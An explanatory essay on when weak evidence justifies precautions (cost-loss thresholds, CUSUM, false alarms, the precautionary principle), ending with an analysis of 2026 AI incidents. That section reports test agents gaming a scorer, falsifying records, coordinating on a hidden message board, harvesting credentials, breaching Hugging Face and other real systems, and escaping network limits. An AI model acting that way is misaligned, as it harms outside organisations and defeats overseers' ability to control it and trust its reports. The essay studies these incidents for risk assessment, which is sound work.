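Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would halve a loss of $100 billion. The precaution is justified if the probability of the loss is above $10 million divided by $50 billion, or 1 in 5,000.

Suppose an organisation faces 1,000 separate dangers of this size, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and takes the precaution every time. It spends $10 billion and can expect to face one disaster, in which the precaution saves $50 billion. About 999 of its 1,000 alarms are false, yet it comes out $40 billion ahead. If each chance were 1 in 5,000, it would break even, with 4,999 false alarms for every true one.

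The evidence needed to reach the threshold depends on the base rate. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 20, which five independent signs with a ratio of 2 each would exceed. If the base rate is 1 in a million, it needs a ratio of about 200.

The threshold for acting is higher for a firm with limited liability, because it would bear only part of so large a loss. For precautions that cost nothing, the threshold is zero. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review of early warnings for climate tipping points, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) point out that such precautions are justified even without a warning system.

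### Misses against false alarms

In practice, organisations often raise an alarm when a risk score passes a threshold, without knowing exactly what the score means. Lowering the threshold catches more events but causes more false alarms. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers illustrate this trade-off in *False Dichotomy Alert* with hypothetical forecasters about as skilled as superforecasters. The table applies three of their alarm settings to 10,000 cases, with each alarm prompting the same $10 million precaution. The gain, in billions of dollars, is the loss prevented minus the cost of all the alarms.

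| Events caught | False alarm rate | Gain if 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous | Gain if 1 in 1,000 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16% | 9.0 | 234 |
| 84% | 50% | −8.0 | 370 |
| 99% | 90% | −40.5 | 405 |

Only the strictest setting saves more than it costs when danger is rarer. If danger is more common, the most sensitive setting is best, but it gains only slightly more than the $400 billion that would come from taking the precaution in all 10,000 cases.

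Distinguishing dangerous cases from safe ones more accurately can turn a loss into a gain. In the same illustration, an ordinary forecaster who catches half of the events raises false alarms in 31% of the other cases. With 1 dangerous case in 10,000, acting on those warnings would lose $6 billion, whereas acting on the better forecaster's warnings would gain $9 billion. Both results assume that forecasters are as skilled at predicting rare catastrophes as they were at predicting much more likely events.

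### Adding up evidence over time

Weak signals usually arrive one at a time, and the danger may begin long after people start watching. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this situation in 1954, the cumulative sum or *CUSUM*. It keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log of the latest likelihood ratio)

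An alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen trigger level.

Suppose a warning sign appears in two-thirds of weeks if a dam has begun to fail and in one-third of weeks if it is sound. A week with the sign has a likelihood ratio of 2, which adds one point on a base-2 logarithmic scale, and a week without it has a ratio of 1/2, which subtracts one point. If the sign appears for two weeks, is absent the next week and appears for the three after that, the running total is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4.

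Without the floor at zero, a safe year would push the total down to about −17 on average. If the dam then began to fail, the total would take about another year to climb back to zero. The floor prevents this delay, and it is justified because a long safe record shows only that the dam was sound in the past.

The trigger level sets the balance between delay and false alarms. If the total has a chance u of rising each week, the average time it takes to climb from k points to k + 1 is

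T(k) = 1/u + ((1 − u)/u) × T(k − 1), starting from T(0) = 1/u

Adding up these times gives the average wait for an alarm, starting from zero:

| Trigger level | Wait for a false alarm at a sound dam | Delay at a failing dam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 171 weeks (3 years) | 12 weeks |
| 8 | 1,506 weeks (29 years) | 21 weeks |
| 10 | 6,108 weeks (117 years) | 27 weeks |

Each extra point roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about three weeks of delay. This trade-off is good if dams take years to fail, but very bad if they take three months.

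Du Plessis and colleagues stress that people also need time to decide and to carry out the decision. Suppose a dam would collapse 30 weeks after it began to fail, and its managers need 12 weeks to respond: 4 to decide and 8 to lower the reservoir. On average, a trigger of 5 leaves them 18 weeks, but a trigger of 8 leaves only 9. If they could decide in a week, they could use the higher trigger and have far fewer false alarms.

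The method depends heavily on the likelihood ratios. If the sign actually appears in 45% of weeks at a sound dam, a trigger of 8 will produce a false alarm about every 139 weeks instead of every 1,506. A wet season that clouded the water for weeks would also inflate the total, because the method would count one cause many times. The total leaves out the base rate, so it is not a probability, and the people who choose the trigger have to allow for how rarely dams fail.

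### Whether false alarms wear out a warning

So far, we have counted only the price of the precaution as the cost of a false alarm. But if false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, the precaution will also prevent less of the loss. If the share of the loss it prevents fell from 50% to 10% in the $10 million example, the threshold would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Tornadoes offer some of the best evidence on the effects of false alarms, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters of them are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce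 casualties by detecting more tornadoes if doing so also produced more false alarms.

This is evidence of a real effect, but not proof, since places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis missed. Survey results are mixed. In one survey, people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, but they did not perceive false alarms as more common than people elsewhere did, so lost trust may not explain their behaviour. Later surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States suggested that worries about complacency were exaggerated.

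The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes Alabama forecaster James Spann, who has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham had been false. Spann may be right, but it is easy to look back at a deadly season and find false alarms that preceded it.

People who hear several false warnings a year may respond differently from people who hear one in a lifetime. The South Carolina residents who evacuated needlessly for Hurricane Bertha gave that experience little weight when the next hurricane approached. Some precautions, such as lowering a reservoir, don't depend on public trust.

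*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning and explaining false alarms afterwards. An organisation that acts on a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe especially needs to do this, and it can say in advance that it expects nothing to happen.

### How often precautions prove unnecessary

Hansen and Tickner found few false alarms among the 88 alleged examples they checked in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. Critics of precaution often claim that regulators waste money on dangers that turn out to be imaginary, but only four of the examples met the chapter's definition of a false alarm: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions connected with saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third turned out to be real risks,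 such as acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for about another third. Most of the rest had never led to regulation, or involved a different hazard or a trade-off between two risks.

Hansen and Tickner's sample can't support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. They began with cases that somebody had called false alarms, and a few authors supplied most of them. Their finding that four of the 88 were real false alarms therefore measures how well those accusations stood up. Finding how often precaution is mistaken would require a sample drawn from all precautionary regulations. The missed warnings in the agency's reports are also a poor comparison, because its editors chose them as cases in which early warnings had gone unheeded.

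The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. A case counts only if regulators acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism therefore doesn't count, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although the claim frightened many parents. Mobile phones remain undecided, because scientists seldom become that confident something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

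In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to judge 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies such as DDT, fluoridation and the contraceptive pill. He started with warnings instead of accusations, which was better because it let him look for features that distinguished true warnings from false ones at the outset, such as who had raised the alarm and how the media had covered it. But the sample is small, and the warnings people remembered long enough to study may not be typical.

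Even a perfect count of false alarms would not show whether regulators had been too cautious. If the loss is large enough to justify acting on a 1 in 5,000 chance, nearly all the alarms should turn out to be false. If nearly all their alarms about such dangers proved true, regulators would probably be waiting too long to act.

### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting before the science is settled. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This mild version fits the cost-loss rule, since a measure can be cost-effective even when the damage is unlikely. Gee notes in *More or less precaution?* that many laws now include the principle.

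Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, and his co-authors defend a much stricter version in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). They would apply it only to *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through the whole system, such as human extinction. In those cases, the people proposing an action would have to show with near-certainty that it was safe. For local harms, including those from small amounts of nuclear power, they would weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. They would severely limit genetically modified crops because these can spread.

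One argument for precaution is that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, and after 50,000 times the chance is over 99%. This is a strong argument against taking such risks repeatedly, but a weaker one when the risk keeps shrinking. If the first exposure carried a 1 in 10,000 risk and each later one were half as dangerous as the one before, the total risk would stay below 1 in 5,000, however many exposures there were.

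They also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. But nearly every option carries some chance of ruin. Banning a new crop might, with a tiny probability, contribute to a famine that brings down civilisation. If banning the crop and allowing it both have infinite expected harm, neither option ranks above the other. Treating the harm of ruin as huge but finite makes a ranking possible, but the ranking then depends on the probabilities.

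Taleb and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn that adding a new intervention to prevent ruin may create new dangers, and they prefer to remove the activity that causes the threat. That is often sensible, but it also means losing the activity's benefits. For example, they discuss golden rice, a crop modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency. They argue that vitamins can be supplied in other ways and that the crop's risks are largely unknown.

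### Taleb against Tetlock

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters known, has argued with Taleb for years about whether forecasting tournaments help with catastrophes. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". They argue that the probability of passing some threshold is nearly useless when losses are *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the harm.

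Suppose that two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. A yes-or-no question would get the same answer for both. The expected loss from outbreaks above a threshold K also depends on how bad they get, as Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, show with this formula:

expected loss above K = K × P(loss > K) + the sum of P(loss > x) over all x above K

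(For a continuous quantity, the sum is an integral.) In many fat-tailed cases, P(loss > x) falls in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The formula then becomes

expected loss above K = K × P(loss > K) × α/(α − 1)

If α is 3 for one disease and 1.1 for the other, the expected deaths are 15,000 for the first and 110,000 for the second. If α is 1 or less, as Taleb and colleagues estimate it is for pandemics, the formula gives infinity. The true figure is finite because deaths can't exceed the world's population, but it depends mostly on outbreaks larger than any on record.

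They conclude that waiting for more data is often a mistake, because the informative events are the extreme ones, which come too late. For risks that multiply and threaten survival, they would require evidence that an activity is harmless before it goes ahead, rather than allow it until there is evidence of harm.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that their programme aimed to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to measure extreme losses. They regard the two projects as complementary, since better forecasting reduces false alarms for a given number of hits, while policy-makers decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

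Taleb and colleagues admit that some claims of risk are frivolous, and someone has to sort those from the serious ones. Tetlock and colleagues' main objection is that this sorting requires a judgment of probability, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Without that judgment, anybody with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, from modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their training may shrink towards nothing as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be for this to happen.

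In their 2023 answer, Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock and colleagues had offered a different example: a president who raises the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% after an intelligence briefing. Under the cost-loss rule, either revision matters only if it crosses the threshold for some available action. The $10 million precaution is worth taking at either 1% or 10%, so the briefing would not change the decision. But if a precaution with the same effect cost $2.5 billion, its threshold would be 5%, and it would be worth taking only after the briefing.

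Taleb's side is right that a good estimate of the probability p is little help when the estimate of the loss L could be off by a factor of ten. Tetlock's side is more convincing on frivolous claims. Theory may show that a harm would spread if it occurred, but restricting one technology while permitting another still implies that the first is more likely to cause that harm.

### Smaller steps and better information

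An organisation rarely has to choose between doing nothing and doing everything. Suppose a chemical plant could cause the same $100 billion loss, and its managers have three possible responses:

| Response | Total cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth choosing above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put emergency crews on standby | $1 million | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Also run at reduced pressure | $10 million | 50% | 1 in 4,444 |
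| Shut the plant | $1 billion | 90% | 1 in 40 |

Each threshold compares a response with the one above it in the table. Shutting the plant costs $990 million more than reducing the pressure and prevents a further $40 billion of loss, so it is worth the extra cost only if the probability is above about 1 in 40. Compared with doing nothing, shutting the plant would seem worthwhile above 1 in 90, but between 1 in 90 and 1 in 40 the managers would do better to reduce the pressure.

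Reversible steps have an extra advantage, because a company can undo them if later evidence shows they are unnecessary. The plant can return to full pressure next month, but not if the company has dismantled it. Du Plessis and colleagues similarly recommend plans that can be adjusted as conditions change, since a decision today may rule out options that would have been useful later.

More information can be worth buying even when the precaution isn't yet worth taking. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 20,000. Reducing the pressure and putting crews on standby would cost $10 million and prevent an expected loss of only $2.5 million. Suppose also that a test detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A bad result would raise the probability to about 1 in 1,100, well above the threshold. If the managers take the precaution only after a bad result, they prevent an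 expected loss of $2.25 million and spend about $0.5 million on average, so the test is worth up to about $1.75 million.

A test is useful only if some result could change the decision. If the only possible precaution were the $10 million one, a bad result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,700. That is still below the 1 in 5,000 threshold for acting, so the managers would carry on as before. Testing also takes time, which is the strongest point in Taleb's argument against waiting for data. A cheap, reversible precaution can protect people while the test is under way.

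The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows that taking an expensive step too early can do harm. The government vaccinated millions of people against an epidemic that never arrived. Hansen and Tickner note that the campaign caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. Preparing for an epidemic may have been right on the evidence available, but the government could have stockpiled the vaccine and started injections only if the virus spread.

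According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while those of doing nothing are usually spread out and delayed. This difference can bias decisions against precaution, but emphasizing it can also lead supporters of precaution to overlook real costs, such as the deaths in 1976.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

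Under the cost-loss rule, the threshold for action falls as the possible loss grows, so a large enough imagined loss can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy a trillion inhabited worlds unless you give him $10. He is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened loss is big enough, even a one-in-a-quintillion chance that he is telling the truth makes paying look wise. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

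Ignoring every probability below some cutoff would rule out the stranger's claim, but it would also mean ignoring real dangers. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, a company could divide a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster into 1,000 stages, each with a chance of about 1 in a million, and ignore them all. Taleb's argument about repeated exposure applies here.

Another answer is to assign lower probabilities to bigger claims. A stranger who threatens a trillion worlds is less credible than one who threatens a single house. But this works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, and nobody has a convincing general reason why it always should.

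In practice, the most useful reply is to count the tiny probabilities on both sides. A precaution is valuable only as far as it reduces the overall chance of catastrophe. Paying the stranger might prevent the destruction of the trillion worlds, but it might also encourage him, or offend some other being with equal powers. Without evidence either way, we have no reason to think paying helps more than it harms. The philosophical problem remains, because the possibilities are unlikely to cancel exactly, and even the slightest imbalance, multiplied by a large enough loss, could still decide the matter.

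A cloudy seep at a dam is different because people know how seepage can lead to collapse and why lowering the reservoir would help. They can also estimate from records of other dams how often such a seep means trouble. In the harder, intermediate cases, the mechanism is plausible but no one has seen it operate, and the estimated probability may be wrong by a factor of 100. The huge stakes are a good reason to spend money on finding out more and on cheap, reversible steps. They are a much weaker reason to take a costly or dangerous precaution, because with an error that large, the true probability could be far below the threshold for taking it.

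## Reading the early warning signs of advanced AI

Advanced AI is one of these intermediate cases. People can describe how an AI system might escape human control and do enormous harm, but nobody has seen it happen. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. How much these incidents should raise our estimate of the risk depends on what caused them and how many other tests ran without one. Deciding in advance which signs would matter also helps.

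### Choosing indicators from a causal map

An *indicator* is something observable, chosen in advance because a change in it would make a danger more or less likely. Cremer and Whittlestone call their indicators canaries and find them in three steps. Experts first list milestones on the way to some major event, such as AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They then draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first allows progress on the second. The last step is to pick out the canaries, which are milestones with many arrows leading out of them or bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

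The first step works better if the questions cover only what each expert knows. Few machine learning researchers can describe the path to human-level AI, but all of them can describe the limitations of the methods they use every day. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with interviews of 25 experts from fields such as computer science and neuroscience. The first of their three candidate canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. They expected it to unlock other abilities, such as continual learning. The second was the ability to break an input into separate parts that a system can recombine. The third was the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

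They drew the map's arrows themselves, without the expert debate that the method calls for, so the map is only an illustration. The canaries are also too vague to serve as alarms. They wrote in 2021, and people could still argue today about whether AI systems have flexible memory, because there is no agreed test for it.

Cremer and Whittlestone would accept many false positives, since watching an unimportant milestone does less harm than missing an important one. That makes sense for deciding what to monitor, but a decision to halt a project needs stronger evidence. They also acknowledge that a map of key milestones could help developers reach them sooner, and that a warning sign is useless if the event follows too quickly for anyone to respond.

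### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies use a method called *indications and warning* to watch for threats such as an invasion. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it to AI. An indicator here is a behaviour that could in theory signal a loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The Institute combines them into warning levels:

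| Level | What observers have found |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns of incidents across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale |

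These indicators are closer to the feared event than Cremer and Whittlestone's milestones, but according to the Institute all seven have already appeared in some form. Another example of deception in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence unless it is more severe than earlier ones or such examples are becoming more frequent. The warning levels mostly track how many incidents people have found, which also depends on how widely people use AI and how hard they look for incidents. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the warning level might rise even though the number of incidents relative to use had fallen by a third.

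The most serious incident of 2026 is also hard to place on the scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it involved attempts at concealment and a real break-in, which suggest level 4.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that can take actions on a computer) and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The investigators, who came from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that some 95% of the agents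 involved were copies of one unreleased research model.

The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out the secret answers that would count as success, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

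Three explanations of this behaviour have very different implications:

- *Faulty test setup*: the developer set a broken task or left a path open, and the models would have stayed within bounds in a sound test.
- *Narrow score-seeking*: the models break rules to pass tests, but rarely do so in ordinary use.
- *A broad tendency*: models become readier to break rules in pursuit of a goal as they become more capable, in tests and elsewhere.

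A faulty setup partly explains what happened. OpenAI had given the agents tasks they could not complete and had not applied the safeguards that protect its released products. But the agents also had to find and combine several previously unknown security flaws, which an innocent misunderstanding would not have required.

Narrow score-seeking explains the persistence and the choice of target. It also fits the results of a later OpenAI test, in which models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Even that reduction may leave many failures. If the rate fell from 1 run in 50 to 1 in 5,000, a million runs would still produce 200 failures.

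OpenAI also found some evidence of a broader tendency. Elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training rewarded some of the cheating. A rise during one training run does not show that more capable models generally behave worse. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

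Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the most relevant questions: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should answer similar questions, as well as whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes.

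The evidence has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, though they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also took part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently in small trials of ways to fool the scorer. If models get better at falsifying records, a clean transcript will become weaker evidence of good behaviour.

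### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. In each case, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular had left a connection open. Three models were involved:

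| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that it was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Concluded that it was real and stopped |

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered its own case as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic has an interest in the milder interpretation, but most of the details support it. Its models reached the internet through an open connection and used basic techniques, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out.

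The main evidence against Anthropic's interpretation is that Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also worked hard to publish malicious software, which then ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic says this fell short of the behaviour it wants, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

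The newest model behaved best, though we would expect it to behave worst if the tendency grew with capability. But Anthropic warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison. The models faced different situations, and a model that continued half the time would still have an even chance of stopping in a single run.

When its report came out, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that other developers' models have stayed within bounds.

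### How many tests and how many causes

Six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. That is a reasonable estimate of the rate for this kind of test, but it is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it recognises that it is attacking a real company, because almost none of the runs reached that point. Models recognised this in five runs and continued in four of them. A writer could accurately quote the first figure to reassure readers or the second to alarm them. The four runs involved the same model, task and target, so the second figure rests on less evidence than it seems to.

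The attack on Hugging Face presents a similar choice. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The agents influenced one another and were mostly copies of the same model, so the attack counts as a single event when estimating the chance of another, and neither figure gives that chance.

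The incidents may also share causes. All three of Anthropic's arose in Irregular's test environment, and so did the cases involving models from Meta and Google. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a broad tendency across the industry, and that an incident at one developer is twice as likely if the tendency exists as if it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 2). Incidents at three developers with separate causes would raise the probability to 67%. If one mistake by a shared contractor caused all three, they would raise it only to 33%. Each model's behavior after reaching a real system could still provide separate evidence.

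The timing of the disclosures means little. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the company found them in July because it had started looking. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is no longer hypothetical, but do not establish an industry pattern.

### How the incidents change an estimate

The following calculation compares the three explanations using illustrative numbers. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that faulty setups explain most such behaviour, a 50% chance that narrow score-seeking does, and a 20% chance that a broad tendency does. The middle columns give the probability of each observation under each explanation, given the observations above it.

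| Observation | Faulty setup | Narrow score-seeking | Broad tendency | Chance of a broad tendency afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents break out and attack Hugging Face | 2% | 40% | 60% | 37% |
| Claude models break into real systems through an open connection | 50% | 50% | 60% | 41% |
| The newest Claude model stops by itself | 60% | 50% | 30% | 29% |

The attack nearly rules out the first explanation as a general account. It raises the chance of a broad tendency from 20% to 37%, but score-seeking remains the most likely explanation, at 61%. Anthropic's break-ins add little because they were about equally likely under all three explanations. The newest model's restraint then reverses much of the increase in the chance of a broad tendency.

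The result depends most on how likely the attack would be if models were only narrow score-seekers. Lowering that probability from 40% to 10% raises the chance of a broad tendency from 29% to 60%. Developers could reduce disagreement about this number by giving models impossible tasks that look like ordinary office work and counting how often the models break rules.

A broad tendency would not make a catastrophe certain either. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% with the tendency and 0.5% without it, the reader's estimate rises from 1.4% to 1.8% using the numbers in the table, or to 3.2% using the changed entry. A reader would be overreacting by moving to near-certainty after reading about the attack, or to zero because the agents were only trying to pass a test.

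### The dispute over scheming

A model is *scheming* when it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Critics of research on scheming think it is easy to read too much into vivid incidents. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the earlier researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers should avoid the same mistakes.

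The records of the July attack are easy to overread in this way. Agents gave themselves names, described themselves as a "swarm" and expressed delight at finding one another. A model trained on human writing might well produce such phrases with or without anything resembling group loyalty, so they do little to show which explanation is right. In its six runs, Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

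Researchers who take the incidents seriously can reply that one well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. Before July, a sceptic could doubt that AI agents would coordinate an attack on an outside company without instructions. The evidence is also more than anecdotal, because the investigators counted messages and participants across about 1,300 transcripts. In many of these, the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on.

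The critics are right that such cases are weak evidence of how often models behave this way or what goals they have. Answering those questions requires comparisons, such as OpenAI's test with its public product's settings. But the July attack did not require any hidden long-term goal, and a model that will break into a company to improve a test score needs to be contained even if it isn't scheming. The dispute matters more for predicting what much more capable models would do, because a model pursuing only a test score might stop when the test ends, while a scheming model might not.

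### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access late that month. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an internal service to fail. The security team closed a flaw and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Within days, agents had built a new message board.

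The outage was a near miss, and OpenAI treated it as a weakness in one service rather than a sign of how its models behaved. The lapse may look worse in hindsight than it was, since OpenAI's teams may have noticed many other strange behaviours that spring which came to nothing.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. No such monitor was running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has studied the attack closely since then, so success on this case doesn't show how well the system would detect a different attack.

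### Acting before proof

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that when its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it was on the engineers who warned of danger. The rule suits a test run because pausing one does little harm and can be reversed.

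Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest level of danger on OpenAI's scale for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, without waiting for proof that the model was that dangerous.

"Cannot rule out" is a usable rule only if it specifies a probability. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and tests would miss the ability 30% of the time if it were present and give a clean result 95% of the time if it were absent. A clean result would lower the chance to about 3.4%. A developer who counts anything below 5% as ruled out would then proceed, while one who requires 1% would not. Without a stated threshold, a developer under commercial pressure can switch from one standard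 to the other and still claim to follow the rule.

Both companies also stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. It used the time to test and strengthen the security of its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI acknowledges that these pauses significantly delayed its research.

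Problems continued after the August pause. In late September, the Associated Press reported another pause in training OpenAI's latest models, after the company disclosed that agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to a later episode on 20 September, when an agent got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A repeat after the August improvements makes it less likely that a few correctable mistakes explained the July attack. This is only modest evidence, because by then OpenAI was monitoring its agents much more closely and would have caught episodes it previously missed.

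According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The cost-loss rule partly supports this change. If competitors carry on, one company's pause prevents a smaller share of the expected harm, so the probability of disaster must be higher to justify it. But the argument is weaker for dangers from a company's own models, such as an attack by its agents during a test, because a pause removes those directly. A promise is also most valuable when it is hard to keep, and the new condition releases Anthropic when competition is closest. The company's quick response in July shows that it will still stop some work voluntarily, though halting tests for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice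 than falling behind.

### Whether warning shots help

A *warning shot* is an incident that reveals a danger while doing far less harm than the catastrophe it warns of. OpenAI uses the term for the July attack. People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether such incidents will come in time and whether anyone will respond well.

One side expects warnings because developers replace models often and AI abilities are uneven. A badly behaved system may therefore attempt something harmful before it is competent enough to succeed. A visible failure also makes regulation easier to defend, since a government can respond to an event instead of a forecast.

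The other side thinks waiting for a warning shot is reckless. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might never establish its role. Harm that grows gradually may never force a decision, and a cyberattack by AI could persuade governments to buy more AI for defence. An incident big enough to change policy might also come too late, or leave governments too busy with its consequences to deal with the cause.

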